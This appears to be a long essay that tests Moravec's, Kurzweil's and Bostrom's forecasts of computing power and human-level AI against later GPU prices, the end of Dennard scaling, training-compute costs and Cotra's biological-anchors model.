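Precision matters even more for home computers, whose fastest part is usually the graphics card. Makers of these cards leave out most of the circuitry for 64-bit arithmetic because games don't need it, but they include plenty for 32-bit numbers (single precision, about seven digits). Since 2018, Nvidia's consumer cards have also had units that multiply grids of 16-bit numbers, the main operation in a neural network. Here are the peak speeds and US list prices of three Nvidia cards.

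| Card | 64-bit | 32-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti, 2018, $999 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 3080, 2020, $699 | 5 × 10¹¹ | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| RTX 5090, 2025, $1,999 | 1.6 × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Moravec predicted in 1998 that 10¹⁴ operations per second would "arrive in home computers before 2030" for about $1,000, or roughly $2,000 in today's money. The RTX 5090 graphics card met that forecast in 32-bit arithmetic in January 2025, five years before the deadline, although its list price covers only the card and shops have often charged more. The RTX 2080 Ti had already met it in 16-bit arithmetic in 2018. In 64-bit arithmetic, hardware at that price is still about 60 times too slow.

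The 32-bit score seems the fairest, because Moravec derived his figure from edge and motion detection in images, which graphics cards do very well. He was right by that score, but a stricter reading could hold him to instructions on an ordinary processor, which is what he counted. A 16-core desktop chip running at 5 billion cycles a second, with each core completing four instructions per cycle, executes about 3 × 10¹¹ instructions a second, which is 300 times too slow.

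Moravec's deadline of 2030 also allowed for slower progress than the yearly doubling he reported for the late 1990s. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, he put personal computers at just over 100 MIPS in 1997, about 20 doublings short of 10¹⁴ ops. With yearly doubling, home computers would have reached that speed in 2017. The 2030 deadline allowed nearly 20 months per doubling.

An earlier version of the forecast was much too cautious. Moravec recalled in 2004 that in the mid-1980s he had expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ ops by about 2020 or 2030. Four of AMD's Radeon HD 5870 graphics cards could reach that speed in 2009, at 32 bits, for about $1,500. By 1998 he expected a hundred times as much computing per dollar by roughly the same date, because newer data showed costs falling faster.

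He assumed, as Bostrom did, that memory would keep pace with speed, but it did not. At one byte for each operation per second, a machine performing 10¹⁴ operations per second would have 10¹⁴ bytes of memory. The RTX 5090 has 3.2 × 10¹⁰, about 3,000 times less. Bostrom had argued that memory would be no harder to provide than speed, so forecasters could concentrate on speed. Kurzweil forecast memory separately, predicting that $1,000 would buy a million billion bits by about 2023. At that year's price of roughly $2 per billion bytes, that much memory cost about $250,000.

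Kurzweil's 1999 book gives three dates for affordable machines that perform about 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The first is 2020, for neural network chips. In 1997, $2,000 worth of these chips performed about 2 billion "connection calculations" per second, each of which passes a signal through one simulated synapse. Doubling that speed every year for 23 years gives about 2 × 10¹⁶. He gave 2025 for an ordinary $1,000 computer, but thought 2020 more relevant because he expected most computing to be neural by then. His chapter on 2019 describes a $4,000 device, in 1999 dollars, that reaches the same speed.

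Kurzweil's later dates for the $1,000 machine varied. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives 2023 in one place and about 2020 in another. In a reply that year to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* quotes, he said 2020. The German magazine Computerwoche printed a later timeline of his in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2020.

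Kurzweil's intermediate prediction came true. His 1999 book predicted that a $1,000 computer would do about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, according to a list of its predictions on the website Fourmilab (2011). That year, the Radeon HD 5870, a $379 graphics card, could do 2.7 trillion 32-bit calculations per second. The main processor in a good PC could do only about a tenth of a trillion, so the prediction holds only if the graphics card counts. It should count, because Kurzweil expected gains from parallel hardware.

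The later targets failed at either precision.

| Kurzweil's forecast | Hardware for the money | Shortfall at 32 bits | Shortfall at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $4,000 (about $6,000 in 2019 money) | Five RTX 2080 Ti cards | 300 times | 37 times |
| 2020: 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | One RTX 3080 | 340 times | 84 times |
| 2025: 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | One RTX 5090 | 190 times | 48 times |

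These ratios favor him because they mostly ignore the cost of the rest of the computer, and because chip makers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, although each connection calculation needs both. The blog Future and Cosmos judged the 2019 forecast more harshly, finding that computers fell short of it by a factor of about 1,000. But it based this on an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000, which was poor value for raw arithmetic.

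Kurzweil's prediction also fell short when measured from his own starting point. His $2,000 in 1997 was worth about $3,200 in 2020, enough for four RTX 3080 cards. Together, at 16 bits, they do about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ connection calculations per second, counting a multiplication plus an addition as one calculation. That is 120,000 times his 1997 figure, or about 17 doublings where he expected 23. Most of the doublings he predicted happened, but the six that didn't left the cards about 70 times slower than expected.

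The broadest data on prices come from *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), a report by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu for the research group Epoch AI. It covers 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or about every 2.1 years for the models that AI researchers typically used. If the slower pace continues from the RTX 5090, a card at the same price will reach 2 × 10¹⁶ at 16 bits around 2039, about two decades after Kurzweil's date.

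### Why the doubling slowed

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the effect Dennard scaling. The power a switching transistor uses is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must move for a given voltage), V the voltage and f the number of switches per second. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor k times smaller. Its capacitance falls by a factor of k, they can lower the voltage by k, and it can switch k times as often. Each transistor then uses k² times less power. Since k² times as many fit in the same area, the chip gives off no more heat than before, though it has more transistors and every one of them is faster.

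This stopped working in the mid-2000s. Transistors leak current even when switched off, and the leakage grows quickly as the operating voltage falls, so designers could not go much below one volt. With V fixed, a smaller transistor switching k times as often uses as much power as the old one, so k² times as many of them produce k² times the heat. Chip makers responded by holding the switching rate, or clock speed, nearly steady. In October 2004 Intel dropped its plan for a Pentium 4 running at 4 billion ticks per second.

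Almost all the later growth in the speed of record-holding supercomputers came from doing more operations at once. LineShine's theoretical peak is 1.5 million times that of ASCI Red, but its processors run only 7.75 times as fast, at 1.55 billion ticks per second compared with 200 million. LineShine has 13.8 million processor cores to ASCI Red's 9,152, a factor of about 1,500, and each core does 128 operations per tick, where ASCI Red's did one. BlueGene/L was already built this way in 2005, with 65,536 cores running at a modest 700 million ticks per second, according to TOP500.

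In 1998 Bostrom wrote that brain-like computation would run well on many moderately fast processors, and in 2000 that Blue Gene would get its power from parallelism rather than from much faster chips. He also warned that computing power per dollar and the speed of individual processors might diverge, which they soon did.

Parallelism does not remove the heat problem, and much of the growth since 2005 came from using more electricity. BlueGene/L drew 716 kilowatts when it passed 10¹⁴ operations per second. LineShine draws 42,220 kilowatts, about 59 times as much, and is 16,000 times as fast. Speed per watt therefore rose about 270-fold, doubling only every 31 months.

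The end of Dennard scaling also explains the size of Kurzweil's error. He described the number of transistors and their speed as each doubling every two years. Together, these trends quadrupled computing power every two years, or doubled it every year. Once speed stalled, only the number of transistors kept growing, which doubles computing power every two years, close to the rate Epoch AI measured.

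Kurzweil also overestimated how fast chip speed rose while it was still rising. To fit twice as many transistors in the same area, engineers shrink each dimension by a factor of about 1.4, and under Dennard scaling that raises speed by 1.4, not 2. Together, the extra transistors and higher speed give a gain of 2.8 every two years, or a doubling about every 16 months. Chips improved faster than this for a while in the 1990s, partly because designers split each instruction into shorter steps, but that method had limits too.

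### Was growth faster than exponential?

Moravec and Kurzweil both claimed that computing power per dollar was doubling in less and less time. Moravec plotted the MIPS that $1,000 had bought since 1900 on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and his points curved upwards. He took the curve as a hint that doubling times would get even shorter, and thought new components might steepen it further. Kurzweil found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the late 1990s.

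Their description of the past was reasonable, but the extrapolation was wrong. The doubling time lengthened to between two and two and a half years, longer than the 18 months Moravec gave for the 1980s. Moravec's predicted date held up because it didn't depend on further acceleration.

Kurzweil's 2001 essay turned the claim into a formula, so it is possible to test it directly. If N is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

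log₁₀ N = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

In ordinary exponential growth, the logarithm of N rises by the same amount every year. Here the expression for the logarithm has the year in an exponent, so the logarithm rises by more each year. The formula implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and between 10 and 11 months by 2026.

For 2019, the forecast gives 5.5 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, about five times what an RTX 2080 Ti could do at 16 bits. For 2026, it gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷, about 260 times the 16-bit speed of an RTX 5090. The overestimate therefore grew by a factor of about 50 in seven years. A bad starting point alone would have kept it roughly constant, so the forecast's growth rate was too high.

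Dan Luu, an engineer who followed the chip industry's roadmaps at the time, criticises how Kurzweil fitted his curves. In Luu's account, Kurzweil plotted points from the era of silicon chips along with one much older point from a different technology, drew what looks like a cubic curve through them, and treated its upward bend as exponential. The older point forced the curve to bend. Luu recalls that chip makers were then racing to beat the industry's official roadmap, which produced a short burst of unusually fast progress. Engineers so widely expected the burst to end and Dennard scaling to fail that undergraduate courses covered it.

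That description of the plot doesn't match the 2001 essay, which uses 49 machines from across the twentieth century. But the larger objection still applies, because a curve fitted to mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and microchips doesn't account for voltage or heat, which determined what happened next. If Luu's memory of the undergraduate courses is right, Kurzweil could have avoided the mistake at the time.

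Kurzweil recognized part of the problem in his 1999 book, which suggests that the apparent acceleration might come from engineers learning to exploit both strands together, a change that could happen only once. He therefore based the book's forecasts on a steady one-year doubling, which he described as the more conservative choice but which was still too fast.

### The components they expected

Kurzweil argued that each computing technology eventually reaches its limits and another replaces it, so overall growth continues. He expected Moore's law, in the narrow sense of ever smaller transistors on flat chips, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. Manufacturers kept shrinking silicon transistors after 2019, though more slowly and at greater cost. Most of the replacements he and Moravec envisioned never got beyond laboratory research.

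**Nanotube circuits were not in common use by 2019.** Carbon nanotubes are rolled-up sheets of carbon one atom thick, and some can act as transistors. Kurzweil wrote that three-dimensional lattices of them would be "a prevalent form of computing circuitry" in 2019. That year, a group at MIT announced a working nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, while commercial chips had billions of transistors, all made of silicon.

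Moravec expected chips to include a growing number of components that exploit the wave behaviour of electrons, such as single-electron switches, starting towards the end of the 2000s. These work better as they get smaller, and he thought they would operate at room temperature at a size of about 0.01 micrometres. The industry did not use them. It kept the conventional transistor and changed its shape, first raising the current-carrying channel into a fin and later wrapping the controlling electrode all the way round it. Moravec correctly predicted that existing methods would take chip features below 0.1 micrometres within a decade, which happened by about 2004.

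Bostrom listed several ways to keep improving silicon chips, and manufacturers have used most of them. Larger 300-millimetre wafers became standard, and extreme ultraviolet light, which can print finer patterns, entered mass production around 2019. Chip makers did not switch their main processors to gallium arsenide, which he also suggested. He also thought that much bigger chips would be possible if they could tolerate defects. Since 2019, Cerebras has sold a chip that takes up most of a wafer and routes signals around its faulty parts.

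**Chip stacking has been partly adopted.** In 1998 Bostrom was excited about a chip-stacking method from Irvine Sensors because it allowed many more connections between neighbouring chips. Kurzweil expected dozens and eventually thousands of layers of circuitry. Flash memory now has more than 200 layers, and AI processors sit beside stacks of memory chips, largely because stacking lets data move between chips faster, which was the reason Bostrom gave. But processors still do nearly all their calculating in a single layer of transistors, because heat can't easily escape from the middle of a stack.

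Moravec noted that a general-purpose machine may need ten or more times the resources of one designed for a single task, as Deep Blue was for chess. He thought researchers would still want general-purpose machines because their tasks keep changing. AI developers compromised by using hardware specialized for matrix multiplication. Nearly all neural networks rely on that operation, so the hardware remains useful when the research changes. Google began using its own neural network chip in 2015, and Nvidia added matrix-multiplying units to its graphics chips in 2017.

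Kurzweil correctly expected neural network calculations to get their own cheap, highly parallel circuits, but he overestimated the saving. He put it at a factor of at least 100, particularly with partly analogue electronics. On the RTX 2080 Ti, 16-bit matrix units are eight times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 can also use 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values, and is then 16 times as fast as at 32 bits. Chip makers can't get many more doublings this way, because four bits can be halved only twice before reaching one.

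## Who would pay for the computing, and the cost of training

BlueGene/L, the first computer to match Moravec's brain estimate, belonged to an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI researchers couldn't use it, so forecasters also had to guess when researchers would get a machine that fast. Moravec and Bostrom both expected funding to be scarce. They based their dates on the computing needed to run a mind and left out the computing needed to train one, which has turned out to be very expensive.

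### Waiting for cheap machines

Moravec wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's computing power and that their successors would pass it within a decade. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI. A twenty-million-dollar machine imitating one person would have to compete with "millions of inexpensive original-model humans", and it could instead run physical simulations that nothing cheaper could handle. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he put at about $1,000 for the "brain".

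The predicted date depends heavily on the assumed budget. In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10¹³ ops before 2010, and $1,000 home machines to take about twenty years longer.

He had some reason to be pessimistic. By his account, general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. They used computers costing a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. By 1990, a $1,000 personal computer was as fast, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. The power available to AI programs then doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

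But Moravec also listed exceptions. Chess programs ran on the largest computers because manufacturers wanted the publicity, and programs for oil exploration and intelligence gathering did because the work paid. This suggests that AI programs run on large computers whenever someone expects a return, but Moravec used a different rule to predict his date.

Bostrom was less pessimistic. He allowed up to ten years between the first capable supercomputer and a leading AI lab having an equivalent machine, or less if funding agencies came to appreciate what AI could do. BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, so the labs had until 2015. They met that deadline easily, since by then sixteen $999 graphics cards could do about 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations per second.

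The delay disappeared for Bostrom's upper estimate. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics chips, capable of roughly 10¹⁸ ops at 16 bits. A month later, Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ on the stricter 64-bit test. By 2024 xAI's Colossus had more raw computing power than any machine in the supercomputer ranking.

### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

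In March 1998 Hanson asked Moravec whether AI progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If the best one mattered, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Moravec replied that taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites would give the rest a hundredfold gain, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still work, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much funding.

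Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. It assumes that the workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, that the cost of computing halves every year, and that human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS. The workstation must therefore become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each get the necessary hardware around year 20, for $200 million a year. In the other scenarios, some researchers are dismissed and their computers go to those who remain.

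| Researchers | Computing power for each, in workstations | Year the hardware is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

The model slightly understates the gain because Moravec reassigned the computers but not the salaries. If the ten people who remained spent the whole $200 million, each would have nearly 200 times the original computing power, which would save about another year.

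Moravec doubted that ten people could do the work. He thought of AI research as repeating evolution by trial and error, with many contributions depending on luck, and wrote that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model needed an economist's production function, a formula for how many successful trials a given number of researchers with given computers can produce. He noted that if adding people never reduced their efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

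Neither of them supplied the formula, and later events partly support both. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, was described in a paper with 31 authors and trained on one of the world's most powerful computers, which is fairly close to the ten-researcher scenario. But OpenAI's small team relied on research that others had paid for, including a network design called the transformer, which a Google team had published three years earlier, and decades of work by many people with ordinary machines.

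The least realistic part of the model was the fixed budget. In the same discussion, the commenter David Villa suggested spending thirty or forty million dollars on a crash project, since a machine slightly better than a human might then improve itself. Moravec answered that the project would cost at least hundreds of millions, because "buying the computer creates the need to keep it fed", and that too few people saw the point. He preferred to work patiently towards AI around 2020.

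He did consider private funding. He told Hanson that "maybe Microsoft or someone else" would greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and he told Villa that a mass market for household and utility robots could attract investment "dwarfing any government program". Private companies, including Microsoft, did provide the money, but they spent it on software, and the robot market he was counting on played little part.

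### The missing term

At Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs roughly 10²³ operations in 30 years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). This is a crude measure of how much computing goes into raising an adult. Forecasters usually left it out when they calculated when a machine would be as fast as a brain. A machine exactly that fast, learning as efficiently as a person, would need 30 years to reach an adult's abilities.

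The omission matters most for Bostrom's early dates, because he suggested that machines might learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. To fit 30 years of learning into one year, a computer must be 30 times faster than one that learns at human speed. That takes about five more doublings, or five to seven years at the pace he assumed. This estimate allows for only one attempt at training, and researchers rarely succeed on the first attempt.

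Moravec's 1998 paper describes big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, which would process large training sets and distil the results into programs to be copied into many robots. He didn't include this training in his calculation. A machine 1,000 times as fast as a brain would do 30 years of a brain's operations in 11 days. The omission affects his forecast less than Bostrom's, because he based it on when brain-speed computers would cost $1,000. At that price, the factory machine would cost about $1 million.

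AI companies now use almost exactly the mechanism Moravec described. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 chips, which together did roughly 6.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. One copy of the model producing 50 tokens a second needs about 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the training machine was around 160,000 times as powerful as a single copy requires. Moravec's factor of 1,000 was about 160 times too low.

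For most language models, a simple formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP).

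| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Multiple of 10²³ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1/200,000 | Two graphics cards at about $500 each |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 | Not published |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 | Not published |
| GPT-4, 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 | Over $100 million |
| Llama 3.1, 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380 | About $60 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 | $5.6 million |
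| Grok 4, 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 | About $500 million |

AlexNet was the image classifier that made neural networks popular again. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the figure for PaLM, a Google language model. The figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are outside estimates, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The costs for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 assume $2 per chip-hour and leave out staff, failed experiments and earlier models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published figures for their strongest 2026 models.

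Training compute rose about a billionfold in thirteen years. Cheaper chips and lower precision account for a factor of perhaps 1,000. The remaining factor of a million came from buying more chips and running them for longer. At the pace Epoch AI measured for hardware prices, a millionfold improvement (20 doublings) would have taken more than 40 years. The budget, which the forecasters discussed least, therefore had more effect than the price trend they studied closely.

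Moravec's premise failed because he compared the cost of a supercomputer with the cost of one worker. Training produces a program that can run in millions of copies, so a $100 million training run spread over ten million users costs $10 per user. He used this reasoning himself in his passage about factory computers. Companies also found customers for systems that fell well short of a human, so they didn't have to wait for a $1,000 computer that matched the brain before spending heavily.

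However, 10²³ operations is not a sound estimate of the training needed for human-level AI. GPT-3 passed that figure in 2020 and could write fluent paragraphs, but it could not do most people's jobs. The figure also omits the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix the old method in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined "transformative AI" as AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. The term is defined by AI's economic effects, so it means something different from both "human-level AI" and "superintelligence".

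Cotra kept the brain estimate and the price trend, and added the computing needed for training. She asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when some project could afford it. To answer the first question, she used six "anchors", each a different way of estimating what it took to produce a human mind. Epoch AI gives the median and weight for each anchor.

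| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All neural computing in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

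The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are far too low. The lifetime anchor is much higher than 10²³, partly because Cotra used a larger estimate of the brain's computing power. But even at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs only about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, so the anchor also seems to include a large allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children.

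Cotra gave most of the weight to the three network anchors. For each, she multiplied the computing a brain-sized network needs per second of experience by the number of training examples and by the "effective horizon length". This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the network better or worse. A guess at the next word can be checked almost at once, while a decision about running a company may take years to prove good or bad. Cotra let the horizon range from one second to a billion seconds, which is why these anchors are so far apart, and she considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

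To estimate when training would become affordable, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that computing prices would halve every two and a half years until they had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Karnofsky's summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks at about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the world's wealth. Projected spending reached the projected cost decades later. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) reports that Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

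### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argued that accounting for training didn't fix brain-based forecasts. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can graph only the first, and in his view they can learn almost nothing about the other two from the brain, because machines use computing so differently. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

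He also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against the past. If better algorithms only halve the computing required every two to three years, someone using 2006 techniques could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with roughly 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found this absurd, since nobody in 2006 knew how to train networks that deep. This was his best argument, and it implied that her dates were too late.

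Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, responded in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He read Cotra's figures as a soft upper bound. He argued that by the time a project can afford the brute-force approach, somebody will probably have used it or found a cheaper one, so new methods would only bring the date forward. He also defended Moravec, whose forecasts of AI within a few decades he thought looked good compared with the common view that AI was nowhere near.

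The bound holds only if brute force works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He mostly suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what one would expect of GPT-4. Models descended from that design did not level off there and are now far more capable. Labs also changed how they train and use these models, so nobody has tested his exact claim about the unmodified design, but scaling worked much better than he expected.

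Yudkowsky's essay imagines Open Philanthropy replying that Moravec made an obvious blunder by failing to count training. Yudkowsky answers that this seems obvious only to people who grew up with deep learning. That is a fair warning against hindsight, but it doesn't excuse Moravec, because the 1998 paper describes factory computers training programs for robots.

### How Cotra's forecast stands now

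Her predicted dates can't be judged yet, but some of her inputs can. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares them with later data from Epoch AI, using a report card by John Crox. Spending and hardware prices were close to what she expected. She assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but in frontier models they improved about threefold a year. Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year, partly because companies trained models for longer, which she hadn't modelled. Combined, the growth in training compute and the better algorithms increased "effective compute" about 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold under her assumptions.

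Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She used a lower rate because a transformative task might be harder to optimise than a simple benchmark, and wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of the error in her estimate came from this adjustment and the rest from the study.

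When Crox put the newer numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was mostly sound. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much computing is required, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

The objection has some support. If algorithms improved threefold a year, Grok 4's training would have taken roughly 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a thousandth of the short-horizon anchor. That anchor covers horizons of up to about 17 minutes, yet according to Alexander, models were completing tasks that take people hours by early 2026. The anchors therefore look too high, though this doesn't refute them, because transformative AI is a higher standard than completing such tasks.

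Forecasters have since kept the part of Cotra's method that deals with growth in computing and dropped the part based on the human brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the length of the coding tasks that models can finish to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated programmer. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that the software forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

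### Would demand carry development forward?

Bostrom made a second forecast about money, and it was better than Moravec's. He expected "enormous economic payoffs" at every step towards superintelligence, along with a military motive, and saw no natural point at which opponents could stop the work. He thought these incentives would easily overcome any resistance until machines reached human level, after which serious political opposition was possible. Even if nobody could guarantee that superior machines would never harm people, he thought developers would probably build them anyway, because some people wouldn't mind being gradually displaced, or because profit, curiosity and ideology would prevent an effective ban.

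The first part of the prediction came true. Companies increased their spending on training at least a millionfold without waiting for human-level AI, and each more capable model brought in customers and investors. Bostrom got the order slightly wrong, since he expected funding to surge once AI reached human level.

There is also good evidence for his claim about safety. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no leading lab stopped. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that AI posed a risk of human extinction. They publicly acknowledged that they had no guarantee of safety, and their companies went on to train larger models.

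His forecast about superintelligence itself is still unresolved, and it would be hard to prove wrong because he gave no date and said only "probably". But he correctly identified who would have to be stopped and why that would be difficult, at a time when Moravec thought a single large AI project was unaffordable.

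## How the software was expected to be made

Even a computer as fast as a brain needs a program, and in 1998 nobody knew how to write one that could think like a person. The forecasters hoped to create such a program by imitating the way a brain learns, by scanning a brain and running the copy, by improving robots in stages, by designing a mind part by part, or by letting circuits evolve. AI developers have since got furthest by training very large neural networks on human writing. Several forecasters described parts of that method years in advance, but none combined them.

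### Learning the way a brain does

Bostrom wanted a machine that would learn the way a child does, because entering knowledge by hand looked hopeless. A team had spent more than a decade typing facts and rules of thumb into a program called Cyc, and he doubted that the project would persuade any skeptic that superintelligence was near.

Besides fast hardware, he thought an imitation of the brain would need the brain's learning rules, a suitable starting structure and plenty of sensory input. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors could already supply the input. The starting structure worried him more, because if every human ability depended on its own complicated inborn wiring, neuroscientists would have to work out all of it before anyone could build an imitation.

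Experiments suggested that they wouldn't have to. When researchers rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, it began responding to visual features. Braille readers who went blind early in life processed touch partly in the brain area that normally handles vision. Bostrom concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general-purpose learner and might use as few as two or three learning rules. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about these principles by 2012.

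Engineers already had a working learning rule, backpropagation, for artificial neural networks. These networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes a signal on. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

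Bostrom thought backpropagation "doesn't scale well". He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose dramatically as networks grew. It also needed a correct value for every output neuron, and he couldn't see who would supply these values outside a few well-defined, specialized tasks. He had more hope for Hebbian learning supplemented with some learning from rewards. Hebbian learning strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together.

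Developers instead used backpropagation to train AlexNet in 2012 and every leading language model since, while Hebbian learning remained a research topic. Bostrom was right that backpropagation needs steeply more computing as networks grow. By the formula for training compute, a network a thousand times larger that trains on a thousand times as much text needs a million times the computing. But he also predicted in the same paper that computing power would keep growing exponentially, and he didn't consider how that would make backpropagation practical for larger networks. AlexNet had about 650,000 units, and its developers trained it in under a week on two graphics cards.

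Predicting the next word of a text avoided Bostrom's other objection, because any piece of writing already contains the correct answers. This is a well-defined, specialized task of the kind he allowed for, but doing it well takes some knowledge of almost everything people write about.

Neuroscientists hadn't worked out the brain's learning algorithm by 2012 and still haven't, so AlexNet's appearance that year matched the prediction only by coincidence. Bostrom's prediction about structure held up better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a stack of nearly identical layers with no grammar or facts built in, and specialized parts form inside it during training. Developers used part of his route by building a general-purpose learner, but they didn't use the brain's learning rules.

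### Scanning a brain and running the copy

Kurzweil expected the software's design to come from the brain. In his 2001 essay he predicted that by 2030 billions of microscopic robots would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries and record every relevant detail from close up. In *The Singularity Is Near* he predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. The 2030 date hasn't passed, but nobody has built anything close to the scanning robots. Software that does much of what he had in mind did arrive by the mid-2020s, but its developers built it without scanning a brain.

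Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap relied on less exotic equipment. Technicians would cut a preserved brain into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes, and software would trace the neurons and turn them into a simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the microscopes to need only modest improvement, but they called for much more automation and a research push on how to tell what a neuron does from how it looks. Their milestones ran from very small nervous systems through insects and small mammals to humans, with no firm date for the human milestone.

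The mapping has gone well. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A cubic millimetre is about 1/1,500,000 of the volume of a human brain.

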